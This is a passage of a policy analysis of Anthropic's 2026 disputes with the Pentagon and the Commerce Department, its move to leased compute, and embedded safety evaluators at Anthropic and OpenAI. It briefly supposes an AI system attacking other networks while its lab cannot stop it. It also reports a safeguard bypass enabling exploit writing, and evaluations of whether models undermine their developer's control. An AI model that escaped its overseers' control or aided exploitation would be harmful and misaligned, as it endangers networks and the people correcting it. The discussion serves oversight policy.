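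The ruling drew objections that it stretches the 2018 law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, even though Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what makes a supplier a risk. Anthropic argues that US companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case.

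The two courts disagree about retaliation, but their rulings can both be in effect because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it may not stop Amazon or Google from doing other business with Anthropic. The restriction that threatened Anthropic's compute was in force for only 27 days, from Hegseth's post to Lin's first order, and no large cloud company is known to have obeyed it.

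### An export order for two models

In June the government acted against Anthropic again, this time over its models' safeguards against misuse. A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards. The bypass reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

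On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and buyers. In a letter of this kind, Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the lists do not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

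Anthropic's letter was far broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement for giving any foreign person anywhere access to the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, whom Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud customers would have exempted.

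Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone the same day, saying it could not block only foreign users at short notice. A company's account typically doesn't show each user's nationality. If an engineering firm in Texas gave 500 employees access to Fable 5 and 40 of them were foreign, Anthropic would have had to identify those 40 or risk an unlicensed export each time one of them used it. Wilfully breaking US export controls is a crime, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to guess who was foreign. If it had already verified every user's nationality, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

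Anthropic lost sales and some of its researchers' time under the order, but it kept its computing capacity and its right to rent machines. It could still run its other models on the same chips and train new ones, though it would have had to keep foreign staff away from Fable and Mythos.

#### The clouds that resell Claude

Mayer Brown describes the directive as company-specific and addressed to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Amazon would have needed its own licence to keep reselling Fable 5. The question mattered less once Anthropic disabled both models for all users worldwide.

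Commerce does not publish these letters, so it may have sent others to cloud companies. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI through the cloud might face the same treatment if Commerce extends its reasoning. A cloud company that received such a letter would have to stop selling a model to foreigners, but could keep renting chips to the lab that made it.

#### How the models came back

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Anthropic confirmed that the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

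Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had accepted a staged release in which the government approved the first recipients of Mythos 5. How much more the letter achieved depends on the terms of the withdrawal. If Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards, or to let the government examine future models before release, Commerce secured a lasting change in safety conduct, which no compute provider is known to have done. If Commerce withdrew the restrictions only because it concluded that the danger had passed, the letter's only further effect was a temporary interruption.

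### Was the June letter lawful, and was it aimed at Anthropic?

Commerce cited two sources of authority. One lets it place temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave that fear a factual basis, but identifies several weaknesses in the order:

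- Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned AI diffusion rule covered model weights.
- Using a model over the internet gives the user answers, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export.
- Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests many legislators thought Commerce lacked authority over remote access.
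- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian accountant.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the letter within weeks, so the legal questions may stay unresolved until it tries something similar.

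Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The timing is consistent with this, since the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation only the week before. Anthropic also said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and Commerce did not publicly explain why those models were safe to leave available.

The evidence of retaliation is much weaker for the June action than in the Pentagon case, where Lin had hostile public statements from Trump and Hegseth and a memorandum that counted criticism in the press as a risk. In June the government had a specific complaint about a specific danger, and several agencies had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly and had few suitable tools. Just Security similarly argues that without broader safety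 rules, Commerce may have no option except private orders to single companies. But the administration had opposed such rules, so this argument is also a criticism of it.

### Pressure through suppliers and pressure on the lab

| | Hegseth's ban, February | Commerce's letter, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Every military contractor, including the large clouds | Anthropic |
| What it would have stopped | All business with Anthropic, including renting it machines | Foreign access to two models |
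| Legal basis | None, as the government conceded | Two legal provisions, both used in new ways |
| Compliance | The large clouds continued all their non-military business | Anthropic disabled both models the same day |
| Time in force | 27 days, until a judge blocked it | 18 days, until Commerce withdrew it |
| Known concession | None on the two limits | A staged release of Mythos 5 to approved organisations |

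A small addition to the bargaining test helps explain the difference. When a government works through suppliers, the lab loses its compute only if the order survives and the suppliers obey it. If *a* is the chance that it survives and *b* the chance that the suppliers then obey, the chance of a cutoff is

*p* = *a* × *b*

Suppose Anthropic's lawyers gave Hegseth's ban a 20% chance of surviving and thought there was a 50% chance that Amazon and Google would then drop the company. *p* would be 10%. If losing both suppliers would have cost $50 billion, the expected cost of refusing would have been $5 billion. A direct order involves no intermediary, so *b* drops out of the calculation. Anthropic also had to decide on 12 June, before any court could rule on whether the letter was lawful, and faced prosecution if it guessed wrong. The cloud providers were able to wait, and within a week they had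 a less burdensome formal notice.

But the two demands were also very different, which may matter more than the route. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up two principles for good. Anthropic told the court that this would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so its cost of complying, *C*, was unusually high. It had also refused in public, which made a retreat more embarrassing. WikiLeaks held out against the payment companies for a similar reason. Commerce's order cost Anthropic sales, but offering Mythos first to defenders of critical infrastructure was close to what the company had already chosen to do in April. If Commerce had ordered Anthropic to build autonomous weapons, Anthropic might well have gone to court.

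Direct pressure alone doesn't guarantee a concession either. Trump's order to federal agencies targeted Anthropic's sales to the government, and agencies such as the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. Anthropic lost customers but kept its two limits.

Hegseth's ban, which was meant to make Anthropic remove restrictions on dangerous uses, is the clearest known attempt by a government to use a frontier lab's suppliers against it. A government that could order Amazon to stop hosting Anthropic for skipping a safety test could also give that order if Anthropic refused to help with surveillance. Elected leaders can decide how the military uses AI, as the Pentagon's supporters would argue they should, without having power over everything else a lab's cloud provider does.

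The June letter may have influenced other labs too. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, another AI developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. The request was part of a voluntary process that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June, but refusing must have been harder two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to switch off two of its models.

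## What changes when a lab builds its own data centres

Commerce's June letter would have had the same effect on Anthropic if the company had owned every chip it used. Pressure through a supplier, by contrast, works only if the lab depends on that supplier. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are arranging to depend less on cloud companies, but so far very little of what they have arranged gives them ownership of a data centre.

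### From shared cloud to full ownership

A lab in a shared cloud rents machines in a building that also serves other customers. The provider owns the chips, runs the software that manages them and can close the lab's account. A lab that needs more computing power may use a dedicated site, which the provider fills with machines for that lab alone. The provider still operates the site, so it sees and controls about as much as in a shared cloud.

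A lab can also lease chips and put them in a rented building. Several companies then share the provider's job. One supplies the building, another buys the chips and leases them to the lab, and a contractor keeps the site running. The lab usually controls the software, including the usage logs. With full ownership, the lab or its parent buys the chips and controls the site, as Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly do for their own labs.

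Suppose a lab trains a model on 60,000 chips for 90 days. A cloud provider knows how many chips the lab used and for how long. A company that leases chips to the lab collects the same rent whether the chips train a model, serve customers or stand idle, so its accounts don't show the run. The contractor at the site could notice the run from the power readings. If the lab owns everything, perhaps no one outside it except the electricity supplier has a record.

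| Arrangement | Private outsiders who could notice the run | Private outsiders who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | The provider, in some detail | The provider |
| Dedicated site run by a provider | The provider, in some detail | The provider |
| Leased chips in a rented building | The contractor and the power supplier, roughly | The contractor, landlord or power supplier; the chips' owner if the lab stops paying |
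| Full ownership | The power supplier, roughly | The power supplier |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI are building

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, described in its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic leases chips and hosts them in dedicated facilities that other companies run for it (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The first facility opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as a company that develops and operates data centres for Anthropic. Forlini reports that the chip leases last five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest. That averages $2.1 billion a month, about two-thirds of Anthropic's full monthly rent to SpaceX.

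Anthropic is therefore changing who it rents from more than it is becoming an owner. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier and roughly 670 times its half-year spending on property and equipment.

The financing is circular because Anthropic can borrow from Broadcom to rent chips that Broadcom supplies and helps finance. Forkast describes a company set up to borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Its lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating, not Anthropic's. Rijo reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes fund Anthropic's rent on the chips.

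OpenAI has announced very large projects, but cloud partners still owned virtually all of the compute it used in Epoch AI's 2026 data. Its best-known site, at Abilene in Texas, is part of Stargate, the programme it announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. The site is dedicated to OpenAI, but Oracle operates the machines as the provider. SB Energy's $439 billion backlog suggests that OpenAI will rely more on SoftBank's data centres, though it is unclear from the figure alone who will own the chips inside them.

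In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed with Broadcom to develop chips of its own design, for installation from late 2026. If the chips work, OpenAI will need Nvidia less and Broadcom more. Both labs are becoming more dependent on Broadcom as they move away from the big clouds.

### Who keeps a hold on the lab

Broadcom or Google could refuse to supply Anthropic's next generation of chips, or attach conditions to the supply, but they get that chance only occasionally. Anthropic's Broadcom leases run for five years, while some of its power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, so a site might go through four sets of chips under one power contract. Between purchases, a chip maker has no obvious way to stop machines already running.

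Lenders can restrain a lab's growth more easily than its conduct. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic's warning that if its partners lose their financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". But a lender normally asks whether the borrower will pay, and a safety test that delays a product makes payment slightly less likely.

The company that owns the leased chips could normally take them back if Anthropic stopped paying. If it took them back over a safety dispute, it would lose its only tenant and might default on its debts, and its lenders would turn to Broadcom. In the bargaining test, *K* would be close to the value of the company's whole business, which makes its threat to take back the chips even less believable than a threat from Amazon.

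The power supplier may be just as dependent on the lab. Anthropic plans to run some facilities on on-site gas generators and has accepted "take-or-pay" terms, under which it pays for what it ordered whether or not it uses it. A supplier with one generating plant and one customer would be unlikely to cut off that customer voluntarily.

SpaceX is the supplier Anthropic is most likely to drop. Anthropic says capacity from Anthropic Direct will replace compute it bought on short-term commitments, and Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceX leases to be the first it gives up. Anthropic would then no longer rent from the only provider that has publicly claimed a right to take compute back on safety grounds.

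Ordinary shareholders will not replace these outsiders. Anthropic plans to give its co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board, so it could in principle insist on caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them.

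### Do labs that rent behave better?

If compute providers make the labs that rent from them more careful, those labs should have better safety practices than labs that own their data centres. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, ranks companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which rents, scored highest in the Summer 2026 edition, although the industry as a whole did badly on the most serious dangers. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) adds that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas.

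The table compares the five labs using the December 2025 edition and adds the date each lab first published a safety framework, which explains what dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The last column comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked companies for access to their most capable internal models and for other private information.

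| Lab | Compute | Index grade, December 2025 | First safety framework | Took part in METR's early 2026 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents | C+ | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Rents | C+ | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Parent owns | C | May 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Parent owns | D | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Owned its main clusters | D | February 2025, as a draft | No |

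With only five labs, chance could explain why the two renters have the best grades and published their frameworks first. If ownership had no effect and every order were equally likely, the two renters would take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five.

Renters also differ from owners in other ways that could explain the grades. Former OpenAI employees with strong views on safety founded Anthropic, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Meta and xAI each answer to one dominant founder. Isolating the effect of renting would require two labs that differ only in who owns their machines, and no such pair exists. The owners' grades also vary widely, with Google DeepMind's closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's.

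A summit deadline explains the framework dates more simply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Meta and xAI promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Both published theirs that month. No lab is known to have attributed any part of its framework to a demand from a compute provider.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman responded by promising the same at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety practices often spread from one lab to another like this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest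 in it. Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, but he at least describes a mechanism and gives an example. Nobody has offered a comparable account of a lab adopting a practice because its compute provider insisted.

Anthropic's move towards leased chips might eventually provide a better test, since researchers could compare the same lab before and after. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because Anthropic is also selling shares to the public and facing new laws.

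### The case for keeping independent providers

The power to withdraw compute may influence a lab even if nobody has used it. Losing its short-term compute for three months would cost Anthropic about $5.8 billion on the earlier estimate. If releasing an untested model raised the chance of that loss by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $58 million, roughly the cost of a month's delay for testing in the bargaining example. A lab's managers might therefore be a little more careful even if nobody threatened them. This effect would be hard to rule out because it would leave almost no evidence, but for the same reason it is a weak basis for policy.

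The argument is more persuasive for emergencies. If a lab's AI system were attacking other companies' networks and the lab's managers could not stop it or would not admit the problem, a cloud company could disconnect the machines and argue about the contract afterwards. Losing the rent would matter much less to it than usual, because *G* would include avoiding a disaster on its own equipment. At a site with leased chips, the contractor's engineers could also disconnect the machines. At a site the lab owns and runs, everyone able to do so might work for the lab.

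Independent providers could also be useful to a future government. While cloud companies still run most of the machines, a legislature could revive SB 1047's duties on cluster operators fairly quickly, because those companies already have the staff and much of the data. If labs run their own sites, the government first has to find or create an independent party to carry out those duties.

The longer a government waits, the harder this is to undo. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and a 20-year power contract that begins in 2028 would last until 2048. If a government decided in 2030 that it wanted independent operators, the sites would already be built and financed for a different arrangement.

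### How the law can reach an owner

A legislature can regulate private companies even when they have signed a long contract with each other. It could require a data centre's owner to install power meters that a regulator can read, to admit inspectors, as Heim and colleagues proposed, or to hire an independent company to operate the site. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a town, so a government can find it and, in an emergency, order the electricity supplier to disconnect it.

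Governments have so far preferred to deal directly with the labs, as with the June letter and the developer duties in California and the EU. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. OpenAI rents its machines, but the government did not need Microsoft or Oracle for the request to work.

The harder problem for a regulator is learning what happens inside a lab. If the lab moves to its own data centres, the regulator loses the cloud company's usage records, but those were never much help in checking safety tests, which someone working inside the lab could check.

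### Evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team of six METR researchers, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's staff who assess risk. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

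In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR, an outsider, had used private evidence to disagree publicly with a frontier lab about a safety threshold. No compute provider is known to have done that, and doing so would probably breach the confidentiality terms of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI.

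The other assessment shows the main limit on this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know they have to take part of the argument on trust.

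OpenAI gives outsiders more limited access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

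Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it as useful work by credible organisations that OpenAI admitted voluntarily. But a lab that admits evaluators by choice can also decline to renew the arrangement, and evaluators who want to return have some reason to be tactful.

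Who should pay is also unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no standards for access or reporting and no established funding system. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a report that frightens customers.

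An embedded evaluator can see much more of a lab's safety work than a cloud company can, but it can't cut off the lab's compute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if labs give the findings little weight in their decisions. Publishing the findings can still prompt someone with more power to act, as the Guardian's report prompted Microsoft to close Unit 8200's subscriptions. A regulator is the obvious candidate. A cloud company could also act, but only if the lab still rents from one.

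### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Amodei set out five principles for a US law on frontier AI. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two principles concern speed. Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government would be able to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

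A law would give the evaluators a right to access instead of leaving it to the lab's discretion. It would also cover every lab, which matters because Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host evaluators whatever its competitors do, but that other measures to control the pace of development must apply across the industry.

All of these duties would fall on the lab, whoever owned its machines, but independent providers could help enforce some of them. If the government blocked a training run, a cloud company could refuse to supply the chips for it, much as Heim and colleagues suggested. The company could do far less to enforce the waiting period, which depends on what the lab's researchers use a model for. An evaluator inside the lab could check this use by reading internal logs and talking to the researchers.
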